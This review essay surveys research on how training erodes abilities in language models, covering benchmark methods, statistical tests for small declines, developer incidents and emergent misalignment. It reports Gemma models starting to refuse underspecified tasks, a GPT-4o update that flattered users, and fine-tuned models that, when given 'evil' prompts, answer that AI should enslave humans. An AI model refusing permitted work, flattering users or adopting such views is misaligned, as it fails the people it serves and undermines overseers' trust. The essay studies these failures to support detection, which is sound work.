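A loss is more serious for users when it affects a whole skill instead of scattered problems. In *CFA*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such losses in Qwen3-VL, a family of models that take images and text. They used reinforcement learning to train models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters on one task at a time: finding a path across a grid, answering questions about medical images, or solving visual puzzles. After 600 steps, they tested each model on ten benchmarks unrelated to the training.

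Instead of reporting only the average change, they sort the benchmarks from the largest fall to the largest rise and average the k worst. They call the result the worst-k curve:

worst-k change = average relative change on the k benchmarks that fell most

With k = 1, this is the single worst result, and with k = 10 it is the ordinary average. The table gives part of the curve for two versions of the 2-billion-parameter model trained on navigation, one with standard reinforcement learning and the other with a remedy called content-free anchoring.

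| k | Standard training | With content-free anchoring |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −40.5% | −3.5% |
| 2 | −26.9% | −2.9% |
| 3 | −21.3% | −2.4% |
| 10 | +0.4% | +10.5% |

With standard training, the model's average score barely changed, but its score on CountBenchQA, which tests how well a model counts objects in a picture, fell from 82.5% to 49.1%. Better results in mathematics and general image questions offset this loss in the average. In 20 of the 68 runs in which the model had learned its new task well enough to be included, the average change was better than −5% while at least one benchmark score fell by more than 20%.

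The worst of ten benchmarks will usually show a drop even if nothing has changed. But the counting score fell by 33 points, far more than its sampling error of about four points can explain. Kumar and colleagues ran most configurations only once, though for navigation with the smallest model they trained with three random seeds and reached the same conclusions.

The largest fall in counting, 67%, was in a 2-billion-parameter model trained on medical images. The model still wrote fluent, well-organised reasoning, but it described objects that were not in the picture, jumped to an answer, or failed to check its count. This case is less worrying as an example of hidden damage because all ten benchmarks fell, by about 36% on average, so any developer who ran them would have noticed.

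### Anchors made of random tokens

Most remedies for forgetting require a developer to know in advance which abilities to protect. Kumar and colleagues avoid this requirement by using content-free anchors, which are long sequences of random tokens. Before training, they run the original model on 1,280 such sequences and store a summary of its predictions at every position. During reinforcement learning, they add a penalty that grows as the model's predictions on the same sequences drift from the stored ones.

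Random inputs can protect the ability to count because an anchor doesn't have to resemble the ability it protects. It only has to be sensitive to the weight changes that would damage that ability, and a large, varied set of random inputs is sensitive to many kinds of change. Real examples protect the abilities they represent more efficiently, but they can leave others completely unprotected. In the navigation test, real anchors worked better with 320 sequences, but with 640, random anchors worked as well as real ones.

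With random anchors, the largest fall on any benchmark ranged from 0.1% to 9.1% across all nine combinations of task and model size. Each standard method that Kumar and colleagues ran on all nine lost at least 36% on some benchmark. Anchoring added about 11% to the time per training step. It also worked in two other model families, where it reduced the largest falls from 43% and 48% to about 5% and 4%. Random anchors can't be relied on to protect abilities closely related to the new task, because training has to change the model's behaviour there and only real examples can show which parts of it should stay the same.

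Kumar and colleagues compared models at the end of training, so their results don't show whether the counting ability would have survived a shorter run. The results do weaken the case for stopping early, because protecting counting did not require giving up navigation performance. The anchored 2-billion-parameter model reached 87.0% on navigation, compared with 70.8% for the standard model in the table.

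Averaging the weights of the original model and a trained one did worse. When the trained model made up 60% of the average, counting fell by about 10%, but navigation reached only 71.5%. Harmon and colleagues likewise found that averaging old and new weights did not reliably reduce forgetting in text models.

### Changes in default behaviour

Standard benchmarks may also miss changes in how a model behaves. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) define forgetting in *CapTrack* as any systematic drift that harms a model's abilities, default behaviour or reliability in carrying out instructions. They combined 28 existing benchmarks to measure all three and tested seven models with up to 80 billion parameters, before and after training on legal or medical text.

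After training on legal data, the largest Qwen model scored slightly higher on a standard knowledge test (by 0.4%) and a standard instruction-following test (by 0.7%), but its performance across languages fell by 16.4%. A developer who ran only the first two tests would miss this loss. A law firm that worked only in English might never notice it either, but the model would be worse for a firm with clients in several countries.

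Thede and colleagues compared instruction tuning with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely. After instruction tuning on legal data, the Llama models' performance across languages fell by as much as 29.4%, and their ability to keep track of a conversation over several turns fell by 16.6%. The Gemma models' willingness to attempt a task with incomplete instructions fell by 54.9%, because they began refusing instead. DPO alone caused much smaller changes.

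Some of this drift is a matter of taste. Gemma's answers became 39.3% less wordy after instruction tuning. CapTrack counts this as forgetting, but some lawyers might prefer it. Declines in multilingual performance or in the ability to keep track of a conversation are harder to justify.

Further training restored some of the lost ability. When Thede and colleagues applied DPO after instruction tuning, the Llama models' loss in following instructions shrank from 13.5% to 1.7%, so the earlier stage had evidently not erased the ability. Replacing legal data with general training data did not consistently reduce forgetting. Limiting how far the weights could move did reduce it, but the models also learned less about law.

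### Does reinforcement learning forget less than fine-tuning?

Kumar and colleagues summarise three arguments that reinforcement learning damages old abilities less than fine-tuning does. Idan Shenfeld and colleagues point out that a model stays close to the original in on-policy training, where it learns from its own answers. They measure closeness by KL divergence, which is zero when two models make identical predictions and grows as their predictions differ. Song Lai and colleagues argue that variance in the rewards restrains the updates, much as a regularization penalty would. Howard Chen and colleagues stress that fine-tuning forces a model to give some probability to every kind of answer in the examples, whereas reinforcement learning can succeed by strengthening one good kind of answer and leaving more of the old behaviour unchanged.

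There is reasonable evidence that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than fine-tuning. In Li and colleagues' runs, temporal forgetting was lower with reinforcement learning for all three models, for example 25.2% against 29.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, although guessing inflates both numbers. Thede and colleagues ran a controlled comparison and found an average loss of 12.7% after instruction tuning and 2.7% after DPO. DPO is not on-policy, because it learns from stored pairs of answers, but GRPO, which is on-policy, produced average losses similar to DPO's in their medium-sized models. Harmon and colleagues, however, saw so little difference between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on reasoning problems that they reported the two together.

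Reinforcement learning can also cause large losses. On the medical images, fine-tuning lowered the 2-billion-parameter model's score on its worst-affected benchmark by 78.8%, and standard reinforcement learning lowered it by 67.4%. Both left the model very bad at counting. Adding weight decay to the reinforcement learning run limited the fall to 31%, so the size of the loss also depended on the training settings.

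Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of tasks. Mao-Lin Luo and colleagues, cited by Kumar and colleagues, argue that the optimistic studies mostly used tasks already covered in pre-training. Learning such a task requires only small changes to the model, while learning a new one may require rebuilding shared parts of the network. This would also explain why the four text-only models that Kumar and colleagues tested forgot far less than their vision models.

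The navigation results fit this account. The 4-billion-parameter model could already solve 27.6% of the navigation problems before training. It reached 93.4% with standard reinforcement learning, and its score on the worst-affected benchmark fell by only 1.2%. The 2-billion-parameter model started at 3.5% and lost 40.5% on counting. The medical task is a partial exception, because the 4-billion-parameter model started at 49.8% and still lost about 25% on its worst-affected benchmark. Kumar and colleagues suspect that it memorised associations between images and answers instead of improving a skill it already had. Across all nine combinations, higher starting scores went with less forgetting, but the correlation was only about 0.4, so a developer cannot rely on a good starting score to mean that the model's other abilities are safe.

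## Would developers notice a gradual decline?

Developers will notice a fading ability only if they have a test for it, run the test often enough, and can tell a real fall in the score from noise. So they usually notice when a well-known skill such as arithmetic drops sharply. They can easily miss a two- or three-point fall in a score over a long run, or any loss of an ability that nobody tests.

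### Having a test and running it

Developers test for more abilities than they used to. The suite that Ettinger and colleagues built for Olmo 3 has 43 tasks, over four times as many as its predecessor, and it tracks mathematics and code during pre-training. Six of the tasks isolate basic skills such as simple arithmetic. Another measure uses chatbot conversations and counts only the hard-to-learn tokens, so that thousands of easy tokens don't hide a change in the hard ones. The team also held back four benchmarks to avoid tuning the model to its own tests.

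Even a suite this broad covers only the skills somebody thought to include. For example, no ordinary benchmark would have revealed the loss of structural in-context learning that Anand and colleagues found in Pythia.

How often developers run a test matters less when the decline is slow. If they run their benchmarks 24 times during pre-training, a decline that lasts a fifth of the run will span about five tests. Test frequency matters more in fine-tuning because it is so short. A developer who tested only after each full pass through the data could have missed the early peak in reliance on the prompt that Goyal and colleagues found.

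Developers who think of a test late can still run it on old checkpoints if they kept them. Marin permanently saved its 8-billion-parameter model every 20,000 steps. As the batches grew, the gap between saved checkpoints widened from about 84 billion tokens to about 336 billion. Checkpoints this far apart are enough to show that an ability has faded, but only roughly when.

### How small a fall can a test detect?

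A benchmark score is an estimate from a limited number of questions. If a model's true accuracy is a and the test has N questions, the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error, is

standard error = √(a(1 − a) / N)

At 70% accuracy on 1,000 questions, the standard error is about 1.4 points. If two checkpoints answer different sets of 1,000 questions, their errors combine, and the standard error of the difference is about 2 points. By the usual convention, developers treat a difference as real only if it is at least about twice its standard error, so the two scores must differ by about 4 points.

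Suppose an ability falls by 0.3 points per checkpoint over ten checkpoints. Each drop amounts to three questions in a thousand, which is too small to detect by comparing neighbouring checkpoints. The total fall of 3 points is also below the 4-point threshold. The developer sees a score that fluctuates and drifts, and has no good reason to stop the run.

A better method is to give both checkpoints the same questions and look only at those that one gets right and the other gets wrong. The statistician Quinn McNemar described this method in 1947. If the checkpoints are equally good, these questions should split about evenly, like coin tosses. Suppose 65 of the 1,000 answers go from right to wrong and 35 go from wrong to right. The score has fallen by 3 points, and if the checkpoints were equally good, 65 or more of those 100 changes would be for the worse only about 0.2% of the time.

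Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, adapted McNemar's test for language models. When the two models are equally accurate, the standard error of the difference is

standard error = √(share of answers that change / N)

With 10% of answers changing, this is 1 point, half the figure for separate sets of questions. The developer can therefore detect the 3-point fall by comparing the latest checkpoint with a fixed early one:

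| Comparison, 1,000 questions | Standard error of the difference | Fall needed to count as real | Chance of detecting a true 3-point fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different questions each time | 2.0 points | 4.0 points | 31% |
| Same questions, 10% of answers change | 1.0 point | 2.0 points | 85% |
| Same questions, 30% of answers change | 1.7 points | 3.4 points | 41% |

Developers normally reuse their questions, but they lose the benefit if they compare only the overall scores. A developer who reused the questions but still waited for a 4-point gap would detect the fall in the second row only about 15% of the time.

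The last row shows a limit of the method. Over a long stretch of training, many answers change for reasons unrelated to the declining ability, which adds noise. OpenR1-7B and its base model, from the previous section, differed on 32.5% of the OlympiadBench problems. At 70% accuracy, the method has no advantage once 42% of answers change, because the two checkpoints then agree no more often than they would by chance. The reference checkpoint therefore has to be old enough for the decline to have added up, but not so old that the model has changed in most other ways too.

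Kübler and colleagues used the method to compare trained models with compressed or otherwise modified versions of themselves. With about 20,000 questions, they detected a drop of just 0.29 points in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Such a small drop was easier to detect because the modifications changed only how a finished model runs, and only about 4% of the answers changed. Two checkpoints far apart in training will usually differ more.

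Their results also show why changed answers shouldn't be counted as losses. When they ran the same model twice with the same command, 1.3% of answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse because of tiny rounding errors. Different software or hardware raised the figure to as much as 2.8%. Two compressed versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model each changed about 9% of the answers, but one lost 0.8 points of accuracy and the other lost none.

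### Wobbling scores and false alarms

Scores also vary because the model itself shifts a little with every batch of training data. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) measured this variation in models from the Allen Institute for AI. Over the last 30 checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter models, accuracy on the science test ARC-Challenge varied by 1.7 points. A developer who compares two checkpoints on the same questions may correctly find that the later one is worse, but the next may be better again, so it takes several poor checkpoints in a row to establish a lasting decline.

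Heineman and colleagues recommend averaging the scores of neighbouring checkpoints to smooth out this wobble. They also suggest replacing accuracy with a measure based on the probability the model assigns to the correct text, which can start to fall before the model's answer switches from right to wrong and accuracy drops. They were trying to predict which training data would work best in larger models, so they did not test how well either change reveals a gradual decline in ability.

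A more serious difficulty is the number of comparisons. A developer who ran 43 tests at 24 checkpoints would make 1,032 comparisons with the reference. Even if the model lost nothing, about 26 of them would show a fall of at least two standard errors by chance. The simplest correction is to require a larger fall, of about 3.9 standard errors. In the example with 1,000 questions, this raises the threshold back up to 3.9 points, so the developer again misses the 3-point fall. The correction is stricter than necessary, because neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other, but running many tests still does not guarantee that a developer will notice a small decline.

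Kübler and colleagues offer a test better suited to a loss confined to one skill. They divide each task's fall in accuracy by its standard error, take the largest result, and simulate how large it would be if the model had not got worse at anything. Like the worst-k curve, this keeps gains on other tasks from hiding the loss. For one compressed 8-billion-parameter Llama model, total accuracy had fallen by only 0.11 points, and a test on all the questions together showed nothing unusual, since a result like that would occur by chance 21% of the time. In the test for the largest single fall, the figure was 1.4%. More than a dozen models were tested, so one result of that kind could still be luck, but it would be a good reason to look at that task more closely.

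Longer tests are the most straightforward remedy, although they take more compute. Kübler and colleagues suggest saving some of it by dropping questions whose outcome rarely changes. They ran a model ten times on a general knowledge and reasoning test of 12,032 questions, with a little randomness in its answers, and the outcome was the same every time on 5,604 of them. The remaining questions included 86% to 89% of those whose outcome changed when they compressed the model. This shortcut carries a risk for monitoring a training run, because accuracy can gradually fall furthest on questions that an early checkpoint always answers correctly, and a developer who had removed those questions would not see the decline.

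### Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

Leading developers have missed changes in their models that users then noticed. The case most relevant to training is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on 25 April 2025. It made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company came to release the update.

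The company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when tested separately. One was a new reward in reinforcement learning, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Results generally looked good in both its standard evaluations and its A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new model. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no test in the launch process measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive results, began rolling it back three days later, and afterwards called the launch decision wrong.

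OpenAI lacked the right test, and more questions or better statistics would not have helped. The A/B tests may even have been misleading, because people can like a model that agrees with them. But the change came from a single update and was obvious within days of release, so it doesn't show that a slow decline would go unnoticed for long. It was also a change in behaviour, and OpenAI did not report any loss of skill.

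OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a second, slower case at the company, in which a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins grew over several generations of models, starting with GPT-5.1. No evaluation score fell and no training measure jumped. The company first looked into it when users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked for the word to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1.

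The cause was a reward for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward gave higher scores to answers that mentioned the creatures. The personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of its mentions of goblins, and the habit then spread to responses that didn't use the personality. By the time OpenAI found the cause, it had begun training GPT-5.5, which had the habit too.

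The goblin incident is the closest of these to a gradual decline, because training caused it and each step was too small to cause alarm. However, the goblins were harmless, and the model had gained a habit instead of losing an ability. The incident also shows that detection becomes much easier once somebody knows what to look for, since OpenAI could then easily follow the habit through training by counting a word.

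Anthropic has published two accounts of falling quality in its Claude models, and neither involved training. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes three faults in the systems that run the models for users. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer prompts. Another occasionally made the model produce characters from the wrong language. The third, in the software that prepares the model for Google's chips, could remove the most probable next token from consideration.

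The routing fault began on 5 August and at first affected about 0.8% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4. Even if all of those requests had failed, the average success rate would have fallen by less than one percentage point. After an unrelated change on 29 August, the share rose to 16% in the worst hour. Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Users complained, but at first Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. Anthropic concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

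Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes three changes to its coding product. The company lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning from a session, and added an instruction to keep answers short. It had tested the instruction for several weeks and seen no drop in any evaluation it ran. When it later ran a broader set, one evaluation showed a 3% drop for two models, and Anthropic removed the instruction.

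These cases are relevant to whether a capable developer would notice a decline of a few percent, but they are not evidence that abilities fade during training, since the models' weights had not changed. Noticing should have been easier than in a training run in some ways, because each change had a definite date and Anthropic could compare the system before and after. It was also harder in some ways, because several faults overlapped, some affected only a small share of users, and the reasoning bug appeared only in sessions idle for over an hour. Developers who test a checkpoint during training work with the model directly and avoid most of these complications.

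### Problems that open projects caught

Published logs from open projects show developers noticing problems in the middle of a run. Hugging Face, for example, restarted SmolLM3 after a trillion tokens, as described in the first section. Once the team suspected the code that split the model across processors, it trained a smaller model with and without the split and found the bug within a day. It decided to restart because the model was on course to perform only about as well as its predecessor while using nearly twice the training compute.

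Marin found a more specific weakness in its 32-billion-parameter model. After a first attempt at the learning-rate decay phase, the model scored 54.7% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems. OLMo 2 32B, which had the lowest GSM8K score of the comparison models, scored 76.4%. The two models had almost the same average over 19 benchmarks, 63.0 for Marin's and 63.2 for OLMo 2 32B, so a developer who looked only at the average would have seen nothing wrong.

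The team traced the low score to test questions that had leaked into the training data in a different format. Surprisingly, this made the model worse at the test. The standard version puts calculations between special tags. The leaked copy lacked these tags, and the model now assigned them a very low probability. Marin went back to the checkpoint from before this phase and repeated the phase with cleaner mathematical data and better shuffling. The GSM8K score rose to 69.1% and the average to 65.2.

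Hugging Face could compare its model with checkpoints from an older model, and Marin could compare its model's scores with those of similar models from other organisations. Both gaps were also large. Neither case shows that the team would have noticed a 3-point decline in an ability, and developers' logs do not record the declines they miss.

Hugging Face also reports a failure that its benchmarks could not detect. While fine-tuning SmolLM3 to act as an assistant, the team asked it to play characters such as a pirate, and it ignored the instructions even though its evaluation scores looked fine. A bug had removed the custom instructions from every training example. Fixing the bug did not change the scores at all, so the benchmarks did not measure whether the model could follow such instructions. The team found the problem by talking to the model, and now advises others to always do the same.

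Informal testing of this kind is useful because testers can notice things they were not looking for, as some of OpenAI's did. It is less suited to detecting a slow decline. Someone who chats with each new checkpoint will notice if the model never plays a pirate when asked, but will hardly notice if the rate falls from 70% to 67%.

Tracking loss separately on different kinds of text can also suggest a decline when the model has lost no useful ability. Marin tracked loss this way while training its 8-billion-parameter model. At step 200,000, the team lengthened the periods in which it temporarily lowered the learning rate. Loss then fell on Wikipedia and several collections of web pages, but rose markedly on text from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan, as if the model were getting worse at informal language. The loss rose because some of those test texts always ended with a space and the training texts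 did not. The longer periods of low learning rate had made the model more confident that a text would not end with a space.

In the same project's short trial runs, adding more text from sources such as Wikipedia and scientific papers improved the loss on similar text but lowered scores on general tasks. The team's explanation is that such sources contain few multiple-choice questions and other formats from which a model learns to follow examples in its prompt. Adding a moderate amount of data made up of worked tasks solved the problem. Because the team measured benchmark scores as well as loss, it noticed the decline before using the new mixture in the main run.

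### What safety checks look for

Companies also run safety tests before releasing a model, but mostly to find capabilities it has gained. According to OpenAI's 2025 account of the GPT-4o update, the company checks whether releasing its most advanced models could cause severe harm, for example by helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Its other safety tests, which can block a launch, mostly concern harm by malicious users. The company had used results on hallucination and deception mainly to track progress, and these results had not directly blocked launches.

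Tests for dangerous abilities flag scores that are too high, so a model that has become worse at biology passes more easily. Developers would have to notice a decline in the ordinary evaluations of mathematics, coding and conversation, which OpenAI used to judge how helpful a model was. After the sycophancy incident, the company said it would consider blocking launches over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality. Of these, a loss of reliability is closest to a gradual loss of capability. This is one company's practice in one year, and other companies' frameworks may differ.

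Checks before release can also miss a gradual decline, because a company naturally compares a new model with the one it will replace. The new model can score higher than the old one on every test and still be worse at some task than its checkpoint from two weeks earlier. To find that out, developers have to run the release tests on earlier checkpoints as well.

### Progress on some text that undoes progress on other text

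Nobody can write a test for every ability, so researchers have looked for signs of trouble in the loss by breaking the average into its parts. One difficulty is that loss on many tokens rises even in a healthy run. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) calls this zero-sum learning, in which weight changes that improve the model's predictions on some tokens worsen its predictions on others.

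They measure it with a number they call destructive interference:

D = 1 − |sum of the changes in loss| / sum of the sizes of those changes

Suppose the loss on two tokens falls by 0.3 each and the loss on two others rises by 0.2 each. The changes add up to −0.2 and their absolute values add up to 1.0, so D is 0.8, meaning that four fifths of the movement cancelled out. The average loss falls by only 0.05. If the loss had fallen on all four tokens, D would be zero.

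Mircea and colleagues trained models with 14 to 472 million parameters and compared the loss on each token at one step with its loss after twice as many steps. Progress slowed abruptly early in training, usually around step 5,000 or 6,000. Over the same period, D, the share of the changes in token loss that cancelled each other out, rose from about 0.5 to 0.95. The overall improvement is the average size of the changes multiplied by 1 − D, so the rise in D alone reduced it tenfold. The changes also became smaller, which reduced it by a further factor of only 1.5.

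When D is 0.95, rises in loss on some tokens undo about 90% of the improvement on the others, but the average loss curve still goes down. Larger models had less of this interference after the slowdown, which may partly explain why they learn more from the same text.

This makes it more plausible that an ability could fade while overall loss keeps falling, but it doesn't show that this happens. Much of the movement may be back and forth, with a token getting worse in one stretch of training and better in the next. Interference did look smaller when the researchers measured it over longer intervals. They also did not investigate whether the tokens that got worse at the same time depended on a common skill. Loss on individual tokens rises far too often for developers to treat each rise as a warning. For a useful warning, they would need to identify a group of related tokens that get worse together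 and stay worse.

### Grouping examples by how their loss changes

The method POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation) forms groups of this kind without a predefined list of skills. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduced it to find moments when a model suddenly learns something while the overall loss curve stays smooth.

The method treats training as movement through a space with one dimension for every weight. At regular intervals, it finds the directions in which the loss curves most sharply, since movement along these is likely to matter. For each example x and direction b, it then estimates how much of the change in loss came from movement in that direction:

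change in loss ≈ (slope of the loss on x along b) × (distance moved along b) + a correction for curvature

Suppose the weights move by 0.05 along some direction. This lowers a token's loss by about 0.1 if the loss has a slope of −2 in that direction, and raises it by about 0.1 if the slope is +2. Adding up these changes over the run gives each token a curve for each direction, and a clustering program groups the tokens whose curves have similar shapes.

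Kangaslahti and colleagues first tried this on a 9-million-parameter model that learned to add three-digit numbers. Some digits of the answer require carrying a one from the column before. When they grouped tokens by their ordinary loss curves, they could recover the digit's position but not the skill of carrying, and only about half the tokens in the best group involved a carry. With POLCA, 97% of the tokens in the best group did. A single token can depend on several skills, and its ordinary loss curve mixes them together.

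They then trained a model with 40 million parameters on Wikipedia. Many of the groups matched points of grammar, such as predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along one direction, the loss for one group fell when the loss for another rose. One of these two groups contained phrases that rename the noun before them, as in "Paris, the capital of France", and the other similar-looking phrases with a different role, such as items in a list. This is a small example of zero-sum learning between two recognisable kinds of text, although the loss generally fell more than it rose.

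As published, however, POLCA would be poor at detecting fading abilities because it discards most of the relevant evidence. For each direction, Kangaslahti and colleagues removed the tokens whose loss had increased along it over the run, which averaged 47% of the tokens in the addition experiment and 53% in the Wikipedia experiment. This suited their aim of finding what the model had learned. A developer looking for lost abilities would keep those tokens and examine them first, but the researchers did not test the method that way.

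POLCA would also be hard to use on a large model. In the addition experiment, the researchers measured the loss on each token every 20 steps, but developers of large models save checkpoints thousands of steps apart. Finding the directions of sharpest curvature also takes a lot of compute, though the researchers think a simpler choice of directions might work nearly as well.

Even a version that worked at full scale could miss strategy substitution, because the training loss may not rise for any group of tokens. To catch this kind of decline, developers would still need to test the ability separately, as Singh and colleagues did.

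## When does stopping early make a model safer?

Stopping early can make a model safer by preserving an ability that safe use depends on, such as giving true answers or following the prompt, or by ending training before the model picks up a harmful behaviour. The Llama2-7B model that Goyal and colleagues fine-tuned is an example of the first. Its reliance on supplied text peaked early, so a doctor who pasted in new dosing guidance would have been safer with an early checkpoint than with the final one, which more often answered from memory.

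### Lost safety training and new harmful behaviour

A model learns to refuse harmful requests during post-training, through the same kind of weight updates that teach it mathematics. If later training changes the weights that refusal depends on, the model can lose this behaviour, just as it can lose the ability to count. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) raises this possibility and cites a 2023 study by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues in which fine-tuning on harmless examples weakened a model's alignment. If safety behaviours erode as other abilities do, developers should test them at every checkpoint, and remedies for forgetting, such as replay, may also protect them.

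A model can also acquire harmful behaviour, so erosion does not explain every case. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The model began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions, for example that AI should enslave humans. They call this emergent misalignment. On a selected set of questions, the fine-tuned model gave such answers about 20% of the time, and the original model never did.

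Two findings suggest that the misalignment in models trained on insecure code is more than a loss of safety training. These models typically still refused openly harmful requests. A base model that had never been through safety training also became misaligned, although in that test it was hard to separate harmful answers from merely insecure code.

### Stopping before misalignment appears

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested whether developers can avoid emergent misalignment by stopping training sooner. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models (4 to 671 billion parameters) on insecure code, and trained a second copy of each model on secure code as a control. Each open-model run was one pass through 5,400 examples, or about 40 steps, and they did nearly all of these runs twice with different random seeds.

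To measure misalignment, Schreiber and Goldstein gave each model 240 unfinished sentences to complete. One was about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code described a murder. Another AI model scored three completions of each sentence from 0 to 10, with 10 meaning fully aligned. They counted a model as misaligned if its average score was significantly lower than that of its secure-code copy.

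GPT-4o became misaligned, as in the original study, but only two of the 12 open models did so in both runs. They were DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, two of the largest. Three others became misaligned in one run out of two. For each of the seven affected runs, the researchers looked for the last checkpoint without a significant difference and measured how much of the insecure-coding skill the model had already learned:

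| Model | Run | Last safe step | Skill learned by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | First | 8 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Second | 8 | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | Second | 36 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | First | 24 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | Second | 12 | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | Second | 32 | 100.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Second | 28 | 87.2% |

In five of the seven runs, the safe checkpoint had at least 90% of the final skill. The other two had 75% and 87%. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that misalignment comes from training on after the model has nearly mastered the task, and that developers can avoid it. (They report saving checkpoints every five steps, although the steps in this table are multiples of four.)

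### How safe is a safe checkpoint?

A checkpoint counted as safe if the difference between its score and that of its control, the secure-code copy, had a p-value of at least 0.05. This can mean there was no difference, or that the scores were too noisy to show one. A "safe" model can therefore have a larger measured gap than a "misaligned" one. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base scored 1.34 points below its control at the end of its first run, but did not count as misaligned because the p-value was 0.205. Qwen3-235B did count as misaligned in one run, though it scored only 1.02 points below its control.

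The safe step also varies with the random seed. For Qwen3-235B, it was 24 with one seed and 12 with the other. A developer who did a trial run with the first seed and then stopped the second run at step 24 would have trained for twice as long as was safe.

Stopping early worked much less well when the researchers replaced insecure code with reckless medical advice. All 12 models became misaligned, and one had no safe checkpoint. The other 11 had theirs between steps 1 and 4, when training loss had completed an average of 39% of its eventual fall, and none had reached 90%. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that bad medical advice is too close to the harm the test measures for a model to learn one without the other.

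They also tested truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a benchmark on which some Pythia models got worse during pre-training. After insecure-code training, scores fell significantly in 13 runs. In 11 of them, an earlier checkpoint avoided the fall and kept 99% of the coding skill on average, though two of these checkpoints were at step 40, almost the end of the run. In the other two runs, truthfulness fell before the model had learned much of the task.

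One of those two was the second run of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base. It was safe until step 36 on the misalignment test but only until step 3 on the truthfulness test. At step 3, it had learned 5.9% of the skill. A developer who used only the misalignment test would have stopped at step 36 and released a less truthful model. This risk is common, since only five of the 15 affected runs had both problems.

Truthfulness also fell in seven of the 12 models trained on medical advice. Schreiber and Goldstein report that stopping early could prevent this in four of six cases while keeping at least 90% of the progress in training loss. They leave out the seventh model, which had no safe checkpoint, so the fairer figure is four of seven.

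The researchers also tested whether early stopping prevents misalignment or only hides it. They gave the models system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation) that told them, for example, to be evil, and measured the share of completions that scored 3 or less. With the "evil" prompt, 45% of the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1's completions scored that low, compared with 36% for the secure-code copy and 74% for the fully trained model. Most of the early-stopped model's harmful answers may therefore reflect a weakness that any fine-tuning would cause.

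The result was worse for Qwen3-235B. With three hostile prompts, the early-stopped model gave misaligned answers 43–48% of the time, close to the fully trained model's 52–53% and about twice the secure-code copy's 21–27%. Stopping early made the model look safe under ordinary conditions, but an attacker could still bring out the harmful behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) lists early stopping among the treatments after which particular prompts could still bring out misalignment.

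The experiment is also unlike most real fine-tuning, because the skill the models kept was writing insecure code, and a developer who found such examples in a dataset would usually remove them. Stopping early is more useful if the developer does not know the data are harmful, or needs the skill for a special purpose. Schreiber and Goldstein give the example of a model that invents bad medical advice to test students but has to grade their answers honestly.

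### Other evidence on timing

Betley and colleagues tracked a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model over five random seeds and saw the same order of events. Models trained on insecure code differed from those trained on secure code in coding behaviour before step 40, but in misalignment only after about step 40. The insecure-code models kept getting better at their task after that point, which the researchers took as a reason to doubt that simple measures such as early stopping would work.

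The two teams therefore disagree less about the order than about how much skill a developer gives up by stopping. Stopping loses little if the model has learned nearly everything by the time misalignment begins, but it is a real trade-off if the model is still improving, as it was in the second Qwen3-235B run. Both teams may be right, since their results come from different models.

Zhang and colleagues' results offer less support for a safe stopping point. They fine-tuned several models on narrow datasets, including risky financial advice, and in most cases the models with lower training loss were more misaligned. They then tried different learning-rate schedules to look for a run that had learned the data equally well but was better aligned. On 24 questions about harmful behaviour, some runs appeared to score up to 16 points better on a 100-point alignment scale than runs with higher loss,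 but on 320 questions the largest such advantage was about two points.

Zhang and colleagues measured training loss rather than the skill itself, so this is not a direct replication. Loss can keep falling after a model has mastered a task, so a safe checkpoint might still exist. But their result suggests that a different schedule will not easily separate learning from misalignment.

*BLOCK-EM* (2026) gives some evidence that the length of training matters. Its method limits how much a small set of internal features linked to misalignment can change during training. This worked well over one pass through the data, but misalignment eventually returned when training continued. Even a developer who uses such a defence may therefore need to limit the length of a run.

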